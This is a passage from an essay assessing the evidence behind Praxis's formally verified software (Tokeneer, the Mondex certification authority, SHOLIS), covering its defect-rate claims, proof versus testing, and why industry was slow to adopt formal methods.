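The overflow is the same problem as in Increment. The program read a number from a configuration file and multiplied it by 10 before checking that it was in range, so an input of one billion would cause an overflow. The team had switched off the overflow checks because the tools of the time could prove few of the conditions involved. A complete run of today's checks would have caught the fault, which did not show up in SPRE's year of simulated use.

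In *A Look at Zero-Defect Code*, Spinellis (2008) describes finding the audit fault just by reading the code. It took him under an hour, and the fault was in the second file he opened. The program keeps a flag to record that something has gone wrong with the log. After deleting a file, it combined the old flag with the new result using "and" where it needed "or". As a result, a failed deletion went unrecorded unless something had already failed, and a successful deletion erased the record of any earlier failure. Barnes says that proving the remaining security properties would have exposed one of the faults, and she almost certainly means this one.

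AdaCore's *Tokeneer*, the page where the company distributes the files, lists four defects rather than five, perhaps because the unreachable branch is hardly a defect. If all five are counted, the defect rate between delivery and 2011 is no longer zero but still low, at 0.5 per thousand lines of core code.

None of those five faults was in the specification. Jim Woodcock and Emine Aydal looked for problems there by building a second model of the station from its requirements. They used it to generate tests that broke one precondition at a time, and found nine kinds of odd behaviour. In one scenario, an authorised user goes in and the latch stays unlocked briefly. A colleague inserts a card that the station rejects, misses the error message and walks in. The software has satisfied the lock requirement throughout, because that requirement covers only who unlocks the door.

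In another scenario, an administrator tries to load new settings from a faulty disk. The station falls back on its default settings, and the administrator does not realise that the update failed. SPRE had found this problem too, and the project had closed it as solved, but it remained. Woodcock and Aydal nevertheless thought Tokeneer secure for its purpose, since all its users would have security clearance and the accidents were unlikely.

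In a 2010 study, Yannick Moy and Angela Wallenburg examined the whole program, including the support software. Barnes reports that the most serious errors were in the support software, which the same engineers had written without SPARK or a formal design. The comparison is useful evidence because the team was the same, although code that communicates with devices may be harder to get right. Derek Jones, a software analyst, gives a less favourable summary of the study in *Bursting the formal methods bubble* (2017). He counts 20 new problems, half of which could cause the system to fail. His count does not separate the core from the support code, so the two summaries are compatible.

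AdaCore, which develops Ada tools, later moved the core to SPARK 2014, a redesigned version of the language. *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018) describes how the company's engineers reduced 234 unproved checks to 39, which they justified by hand. Most of the 39 concerned text strings whose maximum length the tool could not determine. The engineers also planted four security flaws in the code, including a back door and a buffer overflow, and the tool detected all four. This is weaker evidence than the outside examinations, since AdaCore chose the flaws and supplies the tool.

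### Praise without sales

Jackson (2008), in *NSA Posts Secrets to Writing Secure Code*, reported that Tony Hoare, whose work underlies much of program proof, called the project "a milestone in the transfer of program verification technology into industrial application". Hoare also valued the files as material for research. Spinellis, however, complained of repetitive code, such as a list that spelled out 17 nearly identical file names, and pointed out that such repetition inflates the number of lines written per day.

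The NSA's verdict is known mostly through Praxis. Croxford's slides quote Randolph Johnson of the NSA as saying that the process produced code faster, more reliably and more cheaply than traditional methods. Jones and Thomas add that the agency had never seen higher productivity. When Thomas made a similar claim on a mailing list in 2017, Derek Jones asked whether there was an internal report to support it, as he could find only congratulations from "the usual suspects". His question was fair, since Johnson was a co-author of the 2006 paper and neither statement includes figures for the projects the NSA had in mind.

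Tokeneer brought Praxis no sales of the SPARK tools and no further NSA projects. Jones and Thomas seem puzzled by this, but the demonstration did little to address a customer's biggest worries. It measured the cost of developing the software but did not include the full evaluation required at the highest levels of the Common Criteria. Evaluators would have had to read Z and spot-check SPARK proofs, and Barnes and colleagues say they have no estimate of what learning those skills would cost. Barnes also thinks companies hesitate to adopt tools unless somebody will support them for 10 or 20 years.

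The project was also an easy case in some respects. It was the smallest system the firm had specified completely in Z, the customer had a Z expert, and the developers were specialists. Tokeneer shows that such a team could carry security requirements through to partly proved code at a reasonable cost, and that the code held up well when outsiders examined it. No second team built the same station by ordinary methods, so the project cannot show how much the method contributed compared with the people. It also cannot show whether an ordinary supplier would do as well. Praxis did train two NSA interns to extend the system, which suggests that newcomers could learn the method with expert help.

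Other projects provide better evidence about scale. Barnes mentions a later system with more than 3,000 Z schemas and about 150,000 lines of SPARK. Chapman (2015), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 16*, reports on a large SPARK program with 152,927 verification conditions. The tools proved 151,026 without help and another 1,701 after engineers supplied extra lemmas, which left 200 for people to review. These are the developers' own figures, but they are strong evidence that SPARK proofs can work on large programs.

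### SPARK and code written by language models

SPARK is now open source. Developers at AdaCore and Capgemini Engineering, which absorbed Altran, maintain its main proof tool, GNATprove. Companies including the chip maker NVIDIA use SPARK to prove critical software. Contracts are now part of Ada itself, so programmers can also run them as tests. Most users never have to look at a verification condition.

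Language models may remove some of the remaining labour. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (2025) considers using SPARK to check the code such models write. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a loop in which an AI coding agent writes security software in SPARK and GNATprove checks it. If a proof or a test fails, the agent receives the errors and tries again. SPARK suits this approach because a proof is equally good whoever wrote the code, and an agent can make many more attempts than a person would tolerate.

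*The Prover Is the Judge* notes that GNATprove cannot certify that a specification matches its intended standard, that the algorithm is secure, or that the running program leaks nothing through side channels such as timing. If an agent writes the contracts as well as the code, somebody also has to check that the contracts guarantee enough. Because its contract guaranteed nothing, Tokeneer's key search passed every proof while testing the wrong variable.

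## The company's own defect figures and the response of the industry

Outsiders examined CDIS and Tokeneer in detail, but Praxis's reputation for nearly faultless software also rests on five defect rates that the company counted itself. Hall published them in his 2007 paper, in a chart covering 1992 to 2003. The chart gives no project names, but other evidence identifies four of the five:

| Year | Defects per KLOC | Probable project | Reason for the match |
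|---|---:|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.75 | CDIS | Hall gives the same rate for CDIS on his website |
| 1997 | 0.22 | SHOLIS, the helicopter-landing system | Six defects in its 27,000 lines of Ada would give this rate |
| 1999 | 0.04 | A certification authority for smart cards | Praxis quoted the same rate for it |
| 2001 | 0.087 | Unknown | Hall does not name it |
| 2003 | 0 | Tokeneer | Praxis reported zero defects |

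The later rates depend on very few defects. At SHOLIS's rate of 0.22 defects per KLOC, Tokeneer's 9,939 lines would have had an expected 2.2 defects. If defects occur independently, the chance of seeing none would have been e^−2.2, or about 11 per cent. At the 2001 rate of 0.087, the chance would have been 42 per cent. The final drop to zero could easily be luck, and later examinations did find five faults in Tokeneer.

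The fall from 0.75 to 0.04 defects per thousand lines is much too large to be chance. At the CDIS rate, the smart-card system's 100,000 lines would have had about 75 defects instead of four. But Praxis counted the defects under different conditions. The CDIS figure covers 16 months, nearly all of them before live operation, while the smart-card figure covers a year of live use. SHOLIS had still not entered naval service in early 2000, so if Praxis counted its defects before then, none of them were found through ordinary use at sea.

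### The smart-card authority

Mondex International, a financial services company that became part of MasterCard, had a payment card that stored electronic cash in a chip. It wanted the card to run other applications too, such as loyalty schemes, without accepting forged ones. According to Ross's (2005) *IEEE Spectrum* article about Praxis, a central computer called the certification authority issued a digital certificate for every genuine application, and a shop's card reader could check the certificate mathematically. A thief who broke into the authority could forge cards in bulk, rather than only the one card they could forge by breaking a single card's security.

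Praxis began by questioning everyone with an interest in the system, including accountants and sales staff, and built a throwaway mock-up of the screens. It then wrote the specification in Z and the code in SPARK. Ross reports that specification took nearly a year, or about 25 per cent of the development, and that testing took 34 per cent. That length of time is hard to reconcile with his other dates, since he says work started in late 1998 and the system went live in 1999. Croxford gives the productivity as 28 lines a day, which implies about 3,600 person-days.

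Praxis repaired four defects during the first year of operation. Rod Chapman, one of its principal engineers, told Ross that three took no more than a few hours each and the fourth took two days.

Hall's paper also shows when the team removed the errors it had made in the specification:

| Stage of removal | Specification errors removed |
|---|---:|
| Specification | 0 |
| Architecture | 57 |
| Design | 14 |
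| Code | 38 |
| Developer's tests | 23 |
| Customer's tests | 4 |
| Operation | 1 |

The team removed 109 of these 137 errors, or 80 per cent, before testing. That is decent evidence that Correctness by Construction caught errors early, as its designers intended. But 38 of the errors lasted until coding, so a specification in Z could still contain many mistakes.

### Fifty times better, or a thousand

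Hall compares the smart-card rate of 0.04 with industry averages that the consultant Capers Jones compiled. These are grouped by the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale of how disciplined an organisation's software process is, and run from 7.50 defects per KLOC at level 1 to 1.05 at level 5. The size of Praxis's advantage depends heavily on which of its projects goes into the comparison:

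| Praxis project | Advantage over level 1 | Advantage over level 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| CDIS (0.75) | 10 times | 1.4 times |
| SHOLIS (0.22) | 34 times | 5 times |
| Unnamed project (0.087) | 86 times | 12 times |
| Smart-card authority (0.04) | 188 times | 26 times |

Hall therefore compared one of Praxis's best results with other organisations' averages. The average of all five Praxis rates is 0.22, which is still about five times better than level 5.

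Ross reports a bigger claim, that Praxis's defect rate was at least 50 and possibly 1,000 times better than the industry standard. He puts conventional projects at 2 to 10 faults per KLOC, and sometimes more. That range is 50 to 250 times Praxis's rate of 0.04, and an advantage of 1,000 times would require a conventional rate of 40. Ross also gives Praxis's average as less than one error in 10,000 lines. Hall claims fewer than 0.1 defects per KLOC in *Correctness by Construction*, a page on his website. This is true of the last three projects in the series, but not of CDIS or SHOLIS.

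Thomas (2020) made a smaller claim in a mailing-list discussion also titled *Correctness by Construction*. He offered "90% fewer defects" than the reader was probably achieving, a tenfold improvement. He explained the next day that he meant the claim to cover far more than the execution of code.

Nobody can test these ratios properly, because the industry averages are so unreliable. The MIT computer scientist Daniel Jackson observes in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* that hardly anyone collects defect data across the industry, and that many companies withhold even the number and severity of the defects they repair.

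A defect count also depends on how hard people look. The smart-card authority was a single installation, whose staff presumably did much the same things every day. Thousands of users trying a program in unexpected ways would find more faults, and so would reviewers reading the code. Martyn Thomas (2021) cited the engine-control software of the Chinook helicopter, where a contractor found 486 anomalies in 18 per cent of the code and stopped the review. An anomaly that a reviewer notices is very different from a fault that a customer asks the supplier to repair. A similar review of the smart-card authority would probably have found more than four things to query.

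### What a free warranty shows

Praxis's free warranties are better evidence than its comparisons, because a supplier that expected many faults would lose money on them. The four smart-card repairs took a total of about three days. At 2 to 10 faults per KLOC, a conventional system of that size would have needed 200 to 1,000 repairs. At the same average time per repair, these would have taken 150 to 750 days, or 4 to 21 per cent of the effort of building the system. In 2018 Thomas told Archives of IT that he knew of no company offering such warranties except Altran UK, Praxis's successor.

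The exclusions weaken this evidence. As with CDIS, a warranty lapsed once anyone but Praxis changed the software. The smart-card warranty also lasted only a year and covered only departures from the specification. It might not have covered an error in the specification itself, so the four defects may not include the specification error that Hall says survived into operation.

Daniel Jackson gives an example of how serious such an error can be. The designers of the Airbus A320 wanted to stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air, so the software blocked it unless the wheels were turning. In 1993 an A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw and aquaplaned. The wheels did not turn, so the software blocked reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. The software had met its specification, so a warranty like Praxis's would not have treated this as a defect.

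### Proof against testing on SHOLIS

SHOLIS provides better evidence about proof, because its developers recorded what proof and testing each found on the same project. The system compares sensor readings on a ship with the safe limits for a helicopter to take off or land, and sounds an alarm when conditions exceed them. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) reports that the project took 19 person-years and the team found 330 faults during development. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Praxis.

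The engineers carried out about 150 proofs on the Z documents. Most of these checked preconditions, to make sure that each operation had a possible outcome in every situation where the specification allowed it. Suppose an operation raises a setting *v* by one, and another part of the specification says that the setting never exceeds *max*. The new value *v*′ must then satisfy two conditions:

> *v*′ = *v* + 1 and *v*′ ≤ *max*

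Such a value exists only if *v* < *max*. If the specification allows the operation at *v* = *max*, the proof fails, and the engineers have to decide what should happen in that case. On SHOLIS, the precondition proofs revealed seven missing cases and eleven operations that contradicted themselves or the system's general rules.

The developers and a separate Praxis verification team had formally reviewed the specification before the proofs began. The provers then found 50 more faults in it. Engineers writing test cases from the same specification found four over the same period, with similar effort.

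Z proof also found more faults per day than any other checking activity. According to a message quoted in Ladkin's *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects* (2016), tests of the complete system came second and integration tests third, followed by code proof, acceptance testing and finally unit testing. All the proof work took 7 per cent of the project's effort. Testing still found most of the faults, as the lecture slides *SHOLIS Analysis* point out.

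Proof and testing also found different faults. While proving the code, the engineers discovered a path through the program that broke one of the rules the safety proofs depended on. A developer then pressed a few buttons on the test installation and put the system into a plainly invalid state. Testing found faults in two critical calculations that involved rounding, which the SPARK tools could not analyse precisely.

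The comparison favours Z proof in two ways. Proof was the first major check after the reviews, when there were more faults left to find. The calculation also leaves out the effort of writing the Z, because Praxis would have written it anyway, but a firm that did not already use Z would have to count that work too. King and colleagues add that they have not analysed how severe the faults were, and that 330 faults from one project cannot settle the matter. They also doubt that proof would have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system, which CDIS was.

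Hall cites the SHOLIS results with approval, but he rejects the idea that proof is inherently superior to other analysis. He writes that proof is "no more a guarantee of correctness than testing", and that proving programs correct will make a negligible difference to quality, which depends on much earlier decisions. These views fit the SHOLIS results, which came mainly from proofs about the specification. The provers found at least ten of the faults because they had to understand the specification thoroughly, not because a proof failed.

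### Why few firms followed

Price was one obstacle. According to Ross, Praxis charged up to 50 per cent more than the standard daily rate. At the top rate, its engineers had to finish in a third fewer days to match a competitor's total. Hall makes the same claim about cost for Correctness by Construction in general as he did for CDIS, again without a matched project to prove it. Andrew Calvert, Mondex's IT liaison for the smart-card project, expected Mondex to save 20 to 25 per cent on maintenance, but over the life of the system, long after it had paid the higher rate.

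The customer also had to wait longer to see anything working. Calvert recalled senior managers asking, a fifth of the way through the project, "Why aren't we seeing code?" He had to tell them they would see nothing until it was half finished. Jones and Thomas describe the same difficulty with managers who feel comfortable only when they can "weigh the code".

Customers were nervous about the mathematics as well, and remained so after Tokeneer. Hall thinks the biggest problem with formal specifications is that the people who need to read them cannot. The shortage of tools made this worse, because it was hard to generate a prototype from the Z specification for them to try. Jones and Thomas complain that many companies will buy a tool as a quick fix but will not make the larger investment in learning a method.

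Other developers doubted that they could repeat Praxis's results. *When Bugs Aren't Allowed* (Coryoth, 2006) recommended the company's methods on the technology forum Slashdot, and one reader replied that small teams can consist entirely of exceptional programmers, but large projects cannot find enough of them. The CDIS study could not rule out exceptional programmers as the explanation for Praxis's results. Windows XP had about 40 million lines of code, but Chapman admitted to Ross that Praxis had never built anything larger than about 200,000 and had no evidence about whether its methods would scale further.

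### Safety standards and the fear of a precedent

A regulator can create demand for formal methods by making them compulsory. In 1989 the UK Ministry of Defence proposed a standard, 00-55, that would require suppliers to specify and verify safety-critical software formally. Several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw it, but the ministry issued it as an interim standard in 1991, applied it to SHOLIS and kept the requirement in the full version of 1997. A later version recommended civil standards instead.

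IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends formal methods for the most critical software but does not require them. Jones and Thomas say this is because major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods mandatory. For the most critical functions in continuous operation, the standard allows at most 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or about one in 11,400 years. A developer would need about 34,000 years of operation without a failure to demonstrate that rate by testing with 95 per cent confidence. A proof can rule out particular kinds of failure that no feasible amount of testing could exclude, though it does not produce a failure rate.

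Thomas attended a meeting at NATS, the air traffic body, before it ordered iFACTS, its new set of tools for controllers. Someone there warned that if NATS gave its regulator SPARK code and formal proofs as evidence of safety, the regulator might always expect evidence that strong. This was an objection to the evidence being too good, but it made some commercial sense, because the precedent could have raised the cost of every later system and reduced the choice of suppliers. NATS went ahead, and Altran UK delivered the system using Z and SPARK.

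Daniel Jackson makes a more respectable argument against compulsory methods. He argues that safety standards often force developers to apply the same outdated techniques everywhere, at great expense, without compelling evidence that any particular technique makes a system dependable. Praxis's defect rates do not refute him, because they do not show how much was due to the method and how much to the people who used it.

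### Who was to blame, and what evidence to ask for

Thomas says the industry has been slow to adopt formal methods because software companies make money too easily without rigour. He told Archives of IT that they win markets by releasing products quickly, and that their customers bear the losses when the products fail. He wants companies that use unsafe programming languages to carry at least some of the liability. That could encourage better engineering, but it could also drive careful suppliers out of risky work. Thomas says that fear of liability made Deloitte want to close Praxis's safety-critical division.

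Jones and Thomas also concede that some researchers may have wanted to see all their ideas in use, even where the receiving organisation was not ready. Jonathan Lawrence, who reviewed their account of formal methods at IBM, advised that one should "not try to be too ambitious". Facebook's later experience supports his advice, because its engineers adopted code-analysis tools as part of their normal work, without having to write formal specifications first. Hall partly blames exaggeration. A year after Praxis advertised Tokeneer as "zero defect secure software", he called the promise of zero-defect software "nonsense" that had helped to cause a backlash.

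Thomas's explanation works best for ordinary commercial software, whose buyers tolerate failures. It works less well for aviation and defence, where many suppliers resisted even though failures are very expensive. In those industries, cost, a shortage of skilled people and fear of new obligations probably mattered more.

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a National Research Council report that Thomas co-edited, found that developers of critical systems did more reviews, documentation and testing than other developers but used basically the same methods, which it judged inadequate. Daniel Jackson, who draws heavily on the report, says developers should instead state the properties that matter most and supply a dependability case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the particular system has those properties. An independent certifier should be able to check the case with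 much less effort than it took to build. The case should list every assumption and leave no gaps for the certifier to fill by intuition.

For SHOLIS, one claim would be that the alarm always sounds when a reading exceeds the chosen limit. The Z and SPARK proofs and tests of the real equipment would support it, assuming, among other things, that the sensors are accurate and the compiler is correct. Praxis had much of this material, but the customer reviewed none of the proofs, and Praxis's own team checked them. A low defect rate on earlier projects would be useful background, but it could not replace the case made for the system being delivered.

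Thomas wants similar rigour for artificial intelligence. In the 2018 interview he said that increasingly autonomous cars will have to withstand attackers who exploit any vulnerability, and that medical AI needs validation "to a very high degree". Such rigour will be difficult to achieve for systems that learn from examples, because nobody has written a precise specification of, say, what a pedestrian looks like.
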